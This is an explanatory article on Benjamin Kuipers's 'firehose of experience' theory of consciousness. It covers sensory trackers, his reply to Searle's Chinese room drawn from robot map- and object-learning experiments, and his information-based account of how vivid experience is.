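# Benjamin Kuipers's "Firehose of Experience" Account of Consciousness

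## The sensory stream and the trackers that follow it

Benjamin Kuipers, an American computer scientist who worked for many years on robots that map unfamiliar places, first published the "firehose of experience" account, a computational theory of consciousness, in 2005. It starts from the engineering problem that an agent with eyes or cameras receives far more data than it can reason about, so it needs a way to keep track of the few things that matter. Kuipers proposes that the agent keeps symbolic pointers into the data, called trackers, and uses them to build a running story of what has just happened. He argues that any animal or machine that does this richly enough is conscious.

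The philosopher John Searle's book *Mind: A Brief Introduction* (2004) prompted Kuipers's theory. It lists eleven features that any theory of consciousness should hope to explain. Searle was a prominent critic of strong AI, the claim that a suitable computational system would have a mind, not merely behave as if it had one. In *Consciousness* (2005), a paper for the national conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Kuipers used Searle's list as the test and firmly supported strong AI. He later posted a revised version that takes "clearer and more definite positions" and adds an appendix on robot learning. In *Sneaking Up On the Hard Problem of Consciousness* (2007), written for an AAAI symposium, he divided the subject into three problems. *Drinking from the firehose of experience* (2008) merged the earlier papers into an article for the journal *Artificial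 Intelligence in Medicine*. Kuipers was still presenting the same architecture in June 2024, in a talk that the US Air Force Research Laboratory recorded.

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how pain hurts. Intentionality is the capacity of a thought or symbol to be about something in the world. For example, a person who sees a rose sees an object out there, not a patch of colour on the retina. The philosopher David Chalmers distinguished an "Easy Problem" of consciousness from a "Hard" one. In Kuipers's wording, the Easy Problem is what consciousness does for an agent and how it works, and the Hard Problem is why any experience feels like anything at all. The first is "easy" only in that scientists know how to state the question and have tools for it; Kuipers expects the work to take decades. The sensory stream and its trackers are part of his answer to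 the Easy Problem.

### A robot in six equations

Kuipers describes the agent and its surroundings as a dynamical system, meaning a set of quantities that change over time according to fixed rules. The 2007 paper states the whole model in six lines.

| Equation | What it describes |
|---|---|
| [ẋ, ẇ] = F(x, w, u) | how the robot's body (x) and the rest of the world (w) change, given their present state and the motor signals (u) |
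| z = G(x, w) | what the sensors deliver (z), given the state of the body and the world |
| mₖ(t) = τₖ(z(t)) | the symbolic description (mₖ) that tracker number k (τₖ) produces from the sensory stream at time t |
| m := Update(m, z) | the revision of the agent's whole internal state (m) in the light of new sensory data |
| Hᵢ := Select(m, z) | the choice of one control law (Hᵢ) out of those the agent has |
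| u = Hᵢ(z, m) | the motor signals that the chosen control law produces |

The first two lines describe the world. For a simple wheeled robot on a flat floor, x is three numbers, two for the robot's position and one for the direction it faces. A dot over a letter means that quantity's rate of change. F is the physics of the situation, including wheel friction, the quirks of the motors and any walls in the way. G is the physics of the sensors, which determines what reading a given situation produces.

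The remaining four lines describe the agent's side. Kuipers defines the agent as only the computational process and counts its body as part of the environment. The agent therefore has direct access only to the sensory stream z, the motor signals u that it sends out, and its internal state m. It has no direct access to x or w, and it does not know F or G. Kuipers adds that the engineer does not know F either and works with simplified approximations. A robot that signals both wheels to turn at the same speed thus has no guarantee that it has travelled in a straight line, and can only check its next sensor readings.

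A control law is a rule that sets the motor signals from the current sensory input and internal state. For example, a robot can follow a wall at a distance of one metre using a law that steers it towards the wall when the range reading rises above a metre and away when the reading falls below. While the law is running, the robot, the wall and the rule form a closed loop in which the motors move the body, the movement changes the readings, and the readings change the motor signals. In this model, an agent runs one control law until it meets a stopping condition, such as the end of the wall, and then selects another.

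In the revised 2005 paper, Kuipers builds the model in two stages. In the first, the world is static and the control law depends only on z. In the second, the world can change by itself, trackers are added, and the control law depends on m as well as z. This lets the robot use the trackers to guide its actions. For example, a robot following a particular person can steer by the tracker's current description of where the person is, without searching the whole image for that person at every step.

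The six lines specify the structure of the loop but leave most of its contents open. According to a footnote in the original paper, "update" alone has to cover managing attention and constructing the agent's narrative of recent events. A thermostat could also fit the scheme, with one number for z and one for u. Whatever is distinctive about the account therefore has to come from the volume of z and what the trackers do with it.

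### How much data arrives

The "firehose" is z(t), all the data arriving from an agent's senses. For a human being it has millions of components: the receptors of two retinas, the cells of two inner ears, touch and pain receptors over the whole skin, and taste, smell, balance and the sense of where one's limbs are. For a robot it is possible to do the sum, and Kuipers does it in a footnote for two ordinary colour cameras:

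2 cameras × 640 × 480 pixels × 24 bits per pixel × 30 frames per second ≈ 442 megabits per second

This is a count of raw data. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, as do successive frames, so the same pictures could be sent in far fewer bits. The retina does some similar compression before sending signals to the brain. Kuipers compares his figure with an estimate from *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), by Koch, McLean and colleagues, who recorded from guinea pig retinas. They estimated that one retina sends the brain about 10 megabits per second. One of the two cameras produces about 22 times as much, but Kuipers warns that the two figures are hard to compare because eyes and cameras encode what they receive so differently.

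Other estimates for the eye vary. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye have a capacity of 1.6 gigabits per second (6 million cells at about 270 bits per second each) and that the optic nerve has a capacity of 100 megabits per second or less. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's intrinsic activity, gives only about one megabit per second for the information leaving the retina. The published figures for the optic nerve differ by a factor of up to a hundred, so no single one is reliable. Kuipers's argument requires only that the stream be much too large for an agent to reason about in full, which is true even at the lowest figure.

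Zheng and Meister also surveyed existing measurements of the rate at which people turn information into behaviour. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits per second. Results from memory championships, blindfolded Rubik's cube solving and laboratory tests of movement give similar figures. The senses take in roughly a gigabit per second, so the rate of behaviour is something like one hundred-millionth of the rate of input.

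That ratio may support Kuipers less strongly than it appears to, because the 10 bits count only choices that matter to a task. As Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, turning one face of a cube counts as a single choice, while finger position, grip, muscle coordination and correction by touch are not counted. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but noted that including unconscious processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). In Kuipers's terms, control laws and trackers may draw heavily on the stream at every moment without adding anything to the 10 bits. The measurement therefore applies to the symbolic, deliberate part of the system, which does seem to need very little information, and does not show that the rest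 of the input is unused.

Kuipers argues that an agent cannot take everything in because symbolic inference and storage are both too slow. The storage argument has held up less well, at least for robots, since an ordinary disk can now hold the roughly 200 gigabytes that two cameras produce in an hour at a combined 442 megabits per second. But a full recording doesn't help an agent that must decide within a second whether to brake, because something would still have to find the relevant part. Kuipers adapts the room from Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment and pictures the stream as a torrent that pours in through one wall and out through the other, while a man inside examines it and notes down fragments. Only simple, local and parallel operations can run on the whole torrent, so anything more elaborate has to work on selected portions, which the agent needs pointers to locate.

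### What a tracker does

A tracker is a process that follows one part of the sensory stream and keeps a symbolic description of it up to date. Kuipers describes it as having two ends. One end is a set of pointers into the stream that mark out a region in space and time, such as the patch of the image that a pedestrian currently fills. The other end is a description that the rest of the agent can reason with, for example that this is a person who is walking to the left and is now near the door. Some values in the description change automatically as the data change. In logical terms, the tracker acts as a name, and facts such as the person's location are statements about the thing it names that are true at some times and not at others.

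Reasoning can create a tracker from the top down, as when an agent that wants its keys sets up a tracker for something key-shaped. A feature of the stream can also trigger one from the bottom up, as when a patch of bright colour "pops out" of a dull scene. Kuipers calls a tracker *bound* to a portion of the stream when the data there satisfy the criteria of the tracker's concept and the tracking is succeeding in real time.

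Keeping the pointers in place is a control problem, and each tracker has its own control laws for it. These use expectations about how the target moves and how its image should look against the background. Engineers have had techniques for this since the radar systems of the 1940s. Kuipers cites the Kalman filter, which predicts where a moving object will be, compares the prediction with the next measurement, and corrects its estimate according to how uncertain each is. Another technique is the "snake", a flexible outline that adjusts to an object's boundary as the boundary changes. The volume of the stream helps with tracking because, at 30 frames a second, most things move very little between frames, so the tracker has only a small neighbourhood to search.

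The harder case is a target that disappears. Kuipers has the tracker predict where the target should be and try for some time to reacquire it. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a pedestrian is at pixel 100 of an image row, moving 2 pixels to the right per frame, when a parked van blocks the view for 15 frames, or half a second. If the speed stays constant, the tracker should predict that the pedestrian will be at pixel 100 + 2 × 15 = 130. An error of 0.2 pixels per frame in the estimated speed would put the prediction off by 3 pixels, and a longer gap would increase the error, so the tracker should widen its search as time passes. If a suitable figure turns up near pixel 130, the tracker binds to it again and continues the old description, including its history. If the pedestrian has stopped behind the van, the search fails. When the pedestrian steps out a minute later, a new tracker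 starts, and it then takes reasoning to conclude that the two descriptions are of the same person. The tracker can also bind, with no sign of error, to a different pedestrian of similar build who comes out at the right moment.

This example exposes a gap in the third equation, which makes the description a function of z(t), the sensory data at the present moment. While the van blocks the view, those data contain nothing about the pedestrian, so they can't yield the number 130 on their own. The tracker must carry over the last position and speed from earlier frames. A Kalman filter does this, and Kuipers plainly has something like it in mind, so the flaw is in the equation, not the idea. But a tracker built from the six lines alone would lose its target whenever something blocked the view.

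A tracker can have subordinate trackers for the parts of the thing it follows. A tracker for a person may have trackers for the head, torso, arms and legs, and an arm tracker may have others for the upper arm, forearm and hand, and so on down to the fingers. The level of detail depends on the quality of the data. When the person moves to the edge of the visual field, where the eye resolves little, the finer trackers drop out, and the person may be tracked only as a "blob" with a location and a size. A quick eye movement brings the image back to the fovea, the small central area of sharp vision, and the finer structure returns.

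Some trackers combine several senses. Kuipers gives the example of an explosion. Its sound takes about 50 milliseconds to reach the common areas of the brain, while its flash takes about 200. People still experience a single event, so some process must match up data that arrived at different times.

The main benefit of trackers is that the agent doesn't have to store most facts in advance. To answer a question about the colour of the pedestrian's coat, for example, it samples the stream at the place the tracker points to and sorts the sample into a colour category. Roboticists describe this as using the world as its own best model.

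Kuipers does not claim to have invented the tracker, and names eight forerunners from psychology, computer vision and robotics. Six of them are Minsky's "vision frames" (1975), Marr and Nishihara's "spatial models", Ullman's "visual routines", Agre and Chapman's "indexical references", the "deictic codes" of Ballard and colleagues, and Coradeschi and Saffiotti's "perceptual anchoring" (2003). The other two, which are the closest to trackers, are ideas about human vision. Zenon Pylyshyn proposed that the visual system has a small stock of indexes, called FINSTs, that stay attached to things as they move, as a finger might stay on a moving coin. Daniel Kahneman and Anne Treisman proposed "object files", temporary records that gather information about one particular object as it moves and changes. Pylyshyn's index corresponds roughly to the pointer end of a tracker, and the object file to the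 descriptive end. Kuipers's contribution is to use this combination in a theory of consciousness, as the link between a flood of data and a reasoning system.

### How many trackers, and what they miss

In 2007 Kuipers thought that "perhaps dozens or even hundreds" of trackers might be active at once, with new ones constantly appearing and old ones vanishing. He repeated the surrounding passage in the 2008 article but left out the number. In the abstract of his talk *Drinking From the Firehose of Experience* (Kuipers, 2024), he wrote of "a relatively small number". He offers no measurement to support either estimate.

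Psychologists study how many objects people can track at once with a task called multiple-object tracking. The experimenter marks a few of a set of identical shapes, removes the marks, lets all the shapes move around the screen, and then asks which ones had been marked. People generally manage only a handful. This limit doesn't necessarily contradict Kuipers's 2007 figure, because the task counts attended objects and he counts trackers, and a person could have dozens of trackers while attending to only a handful of objects. In his hierarchy of body parts, tracking one person takes seven trackers (the whole body, head, torso, two arms and two legs), so tracking four people takes 28. He also allows trackers that run with little or no attention, such as one that keeps up the agent's own position in the room. However, he gives no rule for what counts as one tracker, so the experiments test his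 figure only weakly.

Kuipers stretches the notion of a tracker further when he suggests that trackers might follow an agent's progress through time or through a hierarchy of goals. A goal is part of the internal state m and has no region in the sensory stream for pointers to mark out, so a goal tracker would lack one of the two ends that define a tracker.

Better evidence for the general picture comes from change blindness, in which people miss surprisingly large changes in a scene. Kuipers attributes this to intense attention to something else and to brief interruptions after which the trackers have to bind to their targets again. He spends only two sentences on it, but the mechanism is easy to fill in. For example, a street scene might go blank for a fraction of a second while a parked car turns from blue to green. Before the interruption, a tracker follows the car. The car's colour is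 available in the sensory stream, but nothing has retrieved it, so the description doesn't include it. After the interruption, the tracker finds a car-shaped region in the expected place and binds to it. Checking the colour now gives "green", and there is no earlier value for it to contradict.

This fits with how people overrate their own vision. Zheng and Meister note that resolution and colour fall off steeply a few degrees from the centre of gaze, yet most people feel that they see a whole scene in sharp detail. They have this impression because they can look at any spot and find detail there. Kuipers draws on the same explanation from the computer scientist Dana Ballard, the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and their colleagues, who hold that people are confident in what they perceive because they can fetch good data on demand, without needing a complete picture in the head.

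Change blindness can also be explained without trackers, if the brain stores a full picture of the scene before and after the interruption but fails to compare the two. In that case, a person who missed the change should often be able to name the car's old colour when prompted. On Kuipers's account, they should be able to do so only if the tracker's description already included the colour, or if the question comes before the old data have left short-term sensory memory.

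## How a robot's symbols could come to refer to things

A tracker's description might contain the symbol "pedestrian", but a programmer can attach any word to a data structure. Kuipers must therefore explain what would make the symbol refer to a pedestrian for the robot itself, not only for the people who read its output. He calls this the Intentionality Problem and takes it from Searle's 1980 Chinese room argument.

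Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in written questions in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters the book prescribes, and passes them back. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, yet he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argues that a computer running a program likewise understands nothing, since it handles symbols only by their form. In Kuipers's summary of the argument, a mind must be more than a computation because minds necessarily have intentionality, which the rule-governed handling of formal symbols necessarily lacks.

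One well-known objection, the Robot Reply, is that the room is cut off from the world. If the computer were inside a robot with cameras and arms, its symbol for a hamburger would be connected to actual hamburgers. Searle answers that the man could do the robot's computing as well. Some of the slips he receives would come from a camera, and some he sends out would move an arm, but he would not know this, and they would all still be meaningless symbols to him.

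Kuipers's version of the room, in which the man receives a torrent of sensory data, builds on an earlier extension of Searle's story by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. The data alone doesn't overcome Searle's objection, because it arrives as uninterpreted signals, and receiving them faster doesn't make them more meaningful. If the data arrived as pictures, the man could start to learn Chinese by matching characters to what he saw.

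Kuipers also argues that all people, including Searle, are "born locked inside our own skulls". They receive coded signals along some nerve fibres and send coded signals along others. If coded input ruled out reference, human thoughts could not be about anything either.

Kuipers also argues that a tracker connects a symbol to the world causally. A pedestrian affects the sensors, the sensors produce data, and the tracker produces the symbol from the data. He expects Searle to call this merely "derived intentionality", borrowed from the programmer who wrote the tracker, much as a road sign gets its meaning from the people who put it up. He answers that a robot could learn its trackers from sensors and motors that nobody had interpreted for it, and that its symbols would then refer to things in their own right. He cites a 1997 experiment as a preliminary demonstration.

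### Learning places from unlabelled numbers

Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, simulated a robot in a 6-by-4-metre room with walls and obstacles. The robot had 29 sensors. Twenty-four measured the distance to the nearest object in directions all around the robot, up to one metre, though one was broken and always read 0.2. Another measured battery voltage, and the last four made up a compass. Two motor signals drove the right and left treads. The learning program received 29 numbers and could send two, but it was not told what any of them meant. The robot's world was easier than a real one in some ways, since the sensors had no noise and only the robot moved.

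The program began by sending random motor signals for five minutes, each lasting one second, and recording the sensor readings. It then compared the sensors in pairs, checking how much their readings differed on average and how differently their values were distributed. Neighbouring distance sensors usually face the same wall, so their readings are similar. The program grouped all sensors linked by a chain of similar neighbours, so a group could include sensors on opposite sides of the robot even if their readings had little in common. It put the 23 working distance sensors in one group and left the broken sensor, the battery sensor and the four compass elements each on their own.

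To recover the group's layout, the program looked for an arrangement of 23 points in which the distance between any two matched the average difference between the corresponding sensors' readings. An exact match could take as many as 22 dimensions, but two accounted for most of the variation. In two dimensions the points formed a ring, with a gap where the broken sensor was.

Once it had a layout, the program could detect motion and its direction from how a pattern of readings shifted around the ring. It tried a range of motor signals for 20 minutes and averaged the motion each one produced. It then applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a data set. The strongest pattern was what a person would call turning on the spot, and the next was moving forward. The motor signals that best produced turning were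 −0.66 and 0.74, which run the treads in opposite directions. For moving forward they were 0.74 and 0.68.

Next, the program generated candidate features from the readings and tested whether it could predict how its own actions would change them. Only the low points in the ring of distances passed this test. To an observer, each low point is the distance to a nearby wall. Turning didn't change this distance. Moving forward reduced it when the low point was ahead, increased it when the low point was behind, and didn't change it when the low point was directly to one side.

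This was enough to build control laws. One kind moves the robot until the distance reaches a target value, and another holds the distance at that value while the robot moves, so that it follows a wall. By adding small turns, the program learned to correct the robot's drift. Whenever a control law finished, the program gave a symbol to the sensor readings at that point. The researchers then drove the robot around the room by choosing among the learned control laws. The program distinguished 12 of these "views" and recognised one of them when the robot returned to the southeast corner.

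These results fit into Kuipers's Spatial Semantic Hierarchy, a scheme for building maps in five levels: raw signals, control laws, discrete actions and their results, a network of places and paths, and distances and directions. In *A Robot Exploration and Mapping Strategy Based on a Semantic Hierarchy of Spatial Representations*, Kuipers and Byun (1991) let the control laws define the places and paths, and added geometry last. Most mapping programs of the time worked out the geometry first and extracted the network from it. The scheme is relevant to Searle because a place symbol stands for wherever a certain control law reliably brings the robot, so no programmer has to supply a list of places.

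The 1997 program learned only the first three levels. Pierce and Kuipers only outlined how a robot could go on to build a map's network of places and paths, although in 2008 Kuipers listed places and paths among the concepts the robot had learned for itself.

The method also failed in some rooms. In a room only half a metre wide, sensors on opposite sides of the robot often gave similar readings, so no two-dimensional layout fitted, and the program identified three basic movements instead of two. In a round room it found no feature it could use, because the distance to a curved wall changes after a few steps forward. Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues later wrote in *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH* (2001) that the 1997 work had solved "a very restricted version" of the problem.

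### Learning objects and what to do with them

Trackers are mainly useful for things that move. In *Bootstrap Learning for Object Discovery*, Modayil and Kuipers (2004) studied such things using a physical robot whose laser measured distances about 12 times a second. The robot kept a map built on the assumption that nothing moved. If the laser hit something at a spot that had once been empty, the program treated the reading as a sign of a movable thing. It grouped such readings within half a metre of each other and started a tracker for each large group. When a thing stood still, the program combined views from different sides into an outline. It sorted the outlines into four classes that it formed itself, which correspond to a recycling bin, a chair, a robot wheelchair and another model of robot. It could also track pedestrians, but their outlines changed too much for it to learn a shape.

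These trackers were much weaker than the ones in Kuipers's theory. They could follow an object through two missing scans but not three, so they would label a pedestrian who spent half a second behind a van as a new object.

Modayil and Kuipers (2007), in *Autonomous Development of a Grounded Object Ontology by a Learning Robot*, added actions. The robot made random movements near an object, and the program searched for conditions under which a movement reliably changed something about the object. For example, the robot learned to push by finding that driving forward moves an object that is within 0.22 metres and almost straight ahead. The researchers then set the robot three tasks, and it succeeded in all ten runs of each.

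| Task | Distance from goal at start | Average distance at end | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn to face the object | 45° | 7.4° | 4.4 seconds |
| Approach the object | 1.8 m | 0.04 m | 21 seconds |
| Push the object to a chosen spot | 2.0 m | 0.09 m | 258 seconds |

The robot also learned the shapes of ten objects and could name them once the experimenters had supplied labels. However, Modayil and Kuipers assumed that it already knew the structure of its sensors and motors, and they gave it a standard map-building program, so it did not start from raw signals. *Bootstrap learning of foundational representations* (Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues, 2006) describes the work on places, objects and actions as a lattice of learning tasks, in which earlier tasks provide what later ones need. That is a reasonable plan for a complete learner, but the object experiments tested only the later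 part of it.

### Whether learning makes the reference the robot's own

Kuipers's reply to Searle requires trackers that the robot has learned. The robots in these experiments came close, but they learned only which things to track, not how to track them. The 1997 robot learned control laws and a set of views, but Pierce and Kuipers gave it in advance an operation called a "tracker", which followed a low point as it moved around the ring. The 2004 robot started its own trackers, but people had written the procedure for starting them and set its thresholds.

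Later robots depend less on hand-written procedures of this kind. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from more than a million hours of unlabelled internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then predict the effects of a robot arm's movements well enough for the arm to pick up and place unfamiliar objects. This makes it more plausible that a system could learn to do a tracker's job. Robots that follow spoken instructions are weaker support for Kuipers, because they generally build on models trained on human text, where people have already given the words their meanings.

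Searle could still object that people chose the learning methods. Kuipers has a good answer, that every learner starts with something. Pierce and Kuipers note that a newly hatched animal embodies far more knowledge than their program did. If built-in learning methods meant that a robot's symbols got their reference from its programmers, a baby's thoughts would have to get theirs from evolution. Searle might reply that evolution, unlike a programmer, has no thoughts that could supply reference. But the 1997 methods were mostly general mathematics with no concept of a wall, so it is hard to see how the robot's symbols could have got their reference from a programmer's thoughts about walls. The researchers did pick features that suited a ring of distance sensors, which gave the robot some help but fell far short of telling it what its symbols mean.

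Searle could reply more forcefully that it doesn't matter who wrote the rules. The man in the room could carry out the whole 1997 procedure by hand, comparing columns of numbers, calculating the principal components, and inventing a new squiggle for each point where a control law finished. No programmer would have given the squiggle a meaning, and the man still wouldn't know that it stood for a corner of a room.

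Kuipers can respond that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of the system. A single neuron doesn't know what its signals stand for either, yet people's thoughts refer to things. Searle accepts that the brain is a machine, but he holds that its biological processes cause the mind and that running a program isn't enough. The comparison with neurons therefore shows that a system can refer to things even if its input is coded, but not that computation can produce reference. To advance the argument, Searle would have to say what neurons contribute beyond processing signals, and Kuipers would have to show that they contribute nothing else.

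### Two accounts of meaning

Kuipers's own position also contains a tension. In his reply to Searle, he says a symbol refers to an object because of the causal chain between them. But elsewhere in the same 2008 article, he writes that meanings "do not reside in the external world" and are entities in the model the agent constructs. Modayil and Kuipers likewise use "object" to mean an item in the robot's knowledge that accounts for a cluster of sensory data, not a thing in the world.

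Suppose a robot drives past a shop window and its tracker classifies a mannequin as a person. On the causal account, the symbol refers to the mannequin, which produced the data. But if a symbol refers to whatever produces it, then the robot's symbol "person" covers both people and mannequins, and the robot has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, a standard difficulty for causal theories of reference.

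On the constructed account, the symbol refers to a person in the robot's model. Kuipers can then explain error as a divergence between the model and the world, which shows up when predictions fail. A robot that waits for the "person" to move will get evidence that something is wrong, but one that passes the window in two seconds may never get that evidence, and it is still mistaken. The constructed account also has trouble with two robots in different buildings that have identical models, each tracking a recycling bin. Each robot's symbol should refer to the bin in front of it, but nothing in the models distinguishes one bin from the other. Kuipers set out to explain how symbols can refer to things in the external world, but on this account they refer only to things in the robot's model.

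The two accounts work better together. The causal chain could determine which thing a symbol is about, while the model determines what the robot takes that thing to be. The robot is then wrong about the mannequin because the symbol refers to the mannequin but the model's description doesn't fit it, even if the robot never finds out. Kuipers doesn't explicitly combine the accounts, but he comes close when he writes that a tracker ties sensory data to the description of an object "(believed to be) in the external world".

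Kuipers would still need to say why the description means "person" and not "person or mannequin". Usefulness might provide an answer, because the expectations that go with the description, such as that the thing may step into the road, generally hold for people and fail for mannequins. That difference could fix what the description means even on an occasion when no expectation fails.

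## Why some experiences are vivid, and why any are felt

A robot could follow an apple with a tracker, and its symbols could refer to the apple, without the apple looking like anything to the robot. Before asking why experience feels like anything, Kuipers asks why some experiences are more vivid than others. He answers that vividness depends on an experience's information content, which he measures by the number of possible experiences it is drawn from. If the possibilities are equally likely, the information content in bits is the base-2 logarithm of their number, so picking one out of eight takes 3 bits.

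Kuipers's example is an apple on a table, greenish-yellow with a few brownish-red streaks. While he looks at it, his concept of the apple is bound to a region of the sensory stream that supplies a huge flow of data, and the experience is vivid. Months later, he remembers only fragments and can no longer answer questions about the apple that he could once have settled with a glance. Someone who reads his description has even less information. A word such as "apple" carries a few dozen bits, and Kuipers thinks that any vividness it has comes from the memories it evokes in the reader.

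Suppose an agent stores an object's colour as one of 4,096 words, which takes 12 bits (2¹² = 4,096). Now suppose a tracker follows the same object in a patch of 50 × 50 pixels. At 24 bits per pixel and 30 frames per second, the patch supplies 1.8 megabits of raw data every second, 150,000 times as much as the word. The word "red" also does not distinguish between the reds of roses, apples and sunsets. An agent that has seen all three can make finer distinctions, and could notice how unusual a sunset-coloured rose is.

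### What rich input does for an agent

Kuipers argues that all this detail has a practical use. Perception involves guessing what caused the sensory data, and some guesses come from expectation or chance. People deprived of sensory input tend to hallucinate, which he takes as a sign that the guessing continues with nothing to correct it. Rich input eliminates the wrong guesses. A dark shape by the door could be a coat, a dog or a burglar, but turning on the light rules out most of these guesses. In principle, ten independent yes-or-no observations can reduce 1,024 hypotheses to one. This gives an agent good reason to want detailed data, but Kuipers presents it as the practical value of qualia, and the data would eliminate wrong guesses just as well in a robot that felt nothing.

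He also argues that the number of bits makes each agent's experience unique. One frame of the 50 × 50 patch contains 60,000 bits. Even if only 600 varied independently, there would be about 10¹⁸⁰ possible patterns, so two agents would practically never receive the same one by chance. Long-term memory holds many such fragments and the links between them, such as the one between a smell and a particular afternoon. Kuipers allows an exception for memories that engineers can copy. Two robots restored from the same backup could match exactly, at least for a moment.

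The copied robots are a problem for Kuipers's argument, which tries to explain why consciousness feels so personal. If the two robots were conscious, each would have its own experiences despite their identical memories, and damage to one would hurt only that one. Unique contents therefore can't be what makes an experience belong to someone. In a footnote, Kuipers accepts Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley's point that two agents with identical stored data might still have different experiences, because each agent's whole computational context affects how it interprets the data. This suggests that counting bits in the data won't be enough.

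### Which information would have to count

Like the figure for the two cameras, the 1.8 megabits in the illustration are a count of raw data, and the patch may contain far less information. If it shows only an evenly lit red card, a single 24-bit colour value describes all 2,500 pixels, and as long as the card stays still, later frames add almost nothing. If it shows television static, with each pixel in each frame independently black or white at random, it carries 2,500 × 30 = 75,000 bits of information per second. Most people would probably say the card is more vivid, whereas the static would be far more vivid if vividness followed information in this sense.

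Kuipers's definition could avoid this problem because it counts possible experiences, not possible pixel patterns. People can hardly tell one frame of static from another, so all those patterns might count as one experience of grey flicker. This reading also fits what Kuipers says about learning. A child can tell chocolate from vanilla, and an adult can learn to tell Lindt from Hershey, although the chocolate has the same effect on the tongue as before. However, the measure then depends on which differences the agent can experience, and nobody can determine that from the sensory stream. The measure also still ranks a finely patterned grey carpet above the red card.

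Pain doesn't fit the measure well either. A toothache has little detail, yet it is very hard to ignore. Kuipers says pain is hard to ignore because its biological purpose is to draw attention to a threat. That is plausible, but it means that the intensity of an experience can depend on its importance as well as its information content.

His ranking of experiences has a similar problem. In 2005 and 2008, he ranked live experience first, then memories and dreams, then colour photographs, and finally verbal descriptions. But someone looking at a photograph is using the live stream, and can answer a new question about the picture by looking again, which Kuipers could not do with the remembered apple. By his own measure, the photograph should rank well above the memory. He may have been thinking of a photograph as a record that leaves out sound, smell and movement, but then he was measuring the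 record rather than the viewer's input. Dreams pose the opposite problem, because Kuipers thinks vivid dreams probably fall between live sight and memory, yet a sleeper's eyes are closed, so most of a dream's information must come from inside the brain.

Damage to the visual cortex can also change a person's experience, even though the eyes still send the same data. Leuenberger (2017) makes this point in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* against the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who had given the data from the sensory nerves as an example of subjective experience. Leuenberger concludes that subjective experience has to include all the data streams in the brain. The objection also applies to Kuipers wherever he attributes vividness to the sensory stream alone.

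One example is blindsight, which can follow damage to the visual cortex. *Beyond self-report*, a paper on measuring mental imagery, describes it as the ability to use vision to interact with the environment without conscious visual experience. A person with blindsight who steps around an unseen chair must be getting information about it from the eyes. Kuipers could reply that this information never enters the person's narrative. If so, vividness depends on whether information enters the narrative as well as on how much of it there is.

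Something similar may happen with mental images. People with aphantasia can't voluntarily form them, but *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found related activity in the visual cortex when such people tried. *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery* (Scholz, Monzel and Liu) objects that this activity lacks the perception-like pattern usually found in imagery. So it is uncertain whether these people have the content of an image without the experience, or no image at all.

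Integrated information theory, a rival account, locates the content of experience in how the parts of a system affect one another. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) measures that content by the structure of these relations rather than by the length of a message in bits. According to *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024), an experience feels the same whether it arises in a dream or from a stimulus. This view avoids Kuipers's difficulty with dreams but gives up his direct link between vividness and the sensory stream.

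### What ratings of vividness follow

Psychologists usually study vividness by asking people to rate their mental images or memories, so the results test only part of Kuipers's claim. Some support it. In *The semantic structure of events consistently influences episodic memory recall over time*, participants rated how vividly they remembered short videos over a week. The average rating fell from 3.52 on the first day to 3.12 in the last of three sessions, and was only 1.84 for videos that participants recalled just once, after a week. Less vivid memories seem to contain less, as Kuipers would expect. However, the researchers defined vividness as how detailed people thought their memories were, which partly guaranteed the connection.

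Some evidence also supports his view that words get their vividness from memory. Participants in *Shedding light on imagined scents* rated the vividness of their visual images at an average of 26.1 out of 35 when prompted by words and 20.7 when prompted by colours. A few bits of text can evidently call up a vivid image. Research cited in *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* found that people with aphantasia, who have no such images, react less than others to frightening stories but no less to frightening pictures.

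Other findings suggest that vividness and detail are distinct. *Vividness of mental imagery reflects a broad range of internally generated visual experiences* describes a study that asked people to think of a banana. About 23% imagined it plain yellow and 45% with black spots. A spotted banana takes more information to describe, but the two groups had nearly the same median score on a standard vividness questionnaire, 114.5 for plain and 112 for spotted. This evidence is only indirect, because the questionnaire measures a person's imagery in general, not the vividness of that particular banana.

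Vivid imagery can also be imprecise. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* describes work by Bergmann and colleagues in which people with a smaller primary visual cortex had stronger but less precise imagery. The anatomical evidence is inconsistent, however, because *Stronger Short-Term Memory, Larger Hippocampi and Area V1* (2025) links high vividness scores to a larger primary visual cortex.

Recent experiments suggest that vividness may depend on the strength of a signal. In *Vivid imagery is reported faster than weak imagery*, Barnett, Mazor and colleagues (2026) reanalysed five datasets in which a total of 323 participants imagined things such as striped patterns, fruit or the sources of sounds, and rated how vivid each image was. In all five, participants took longer to report weak images than vivid ones. People are also slower to report that a faint pattern is absent than that it is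 present, so Barnett and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may judge the strength of both imagined and perceived things. The evidence for a shared mechanism is mixed. Two datasets allowed a comparison of each person's delays in the two tasks, and the delays were positively correlated in only one of them.

In those two datasets, participants watched moving visual noise, like television static, while they imagined a striped pattern. The noise gave them plenty of unpredictable data on every trial, yet their ratings of the imagined pattern varied, so a high flow of data through the eyes doesn't make everything in experience vivid. This doesn't refute Kuipers, because participants weren't rating the noise.

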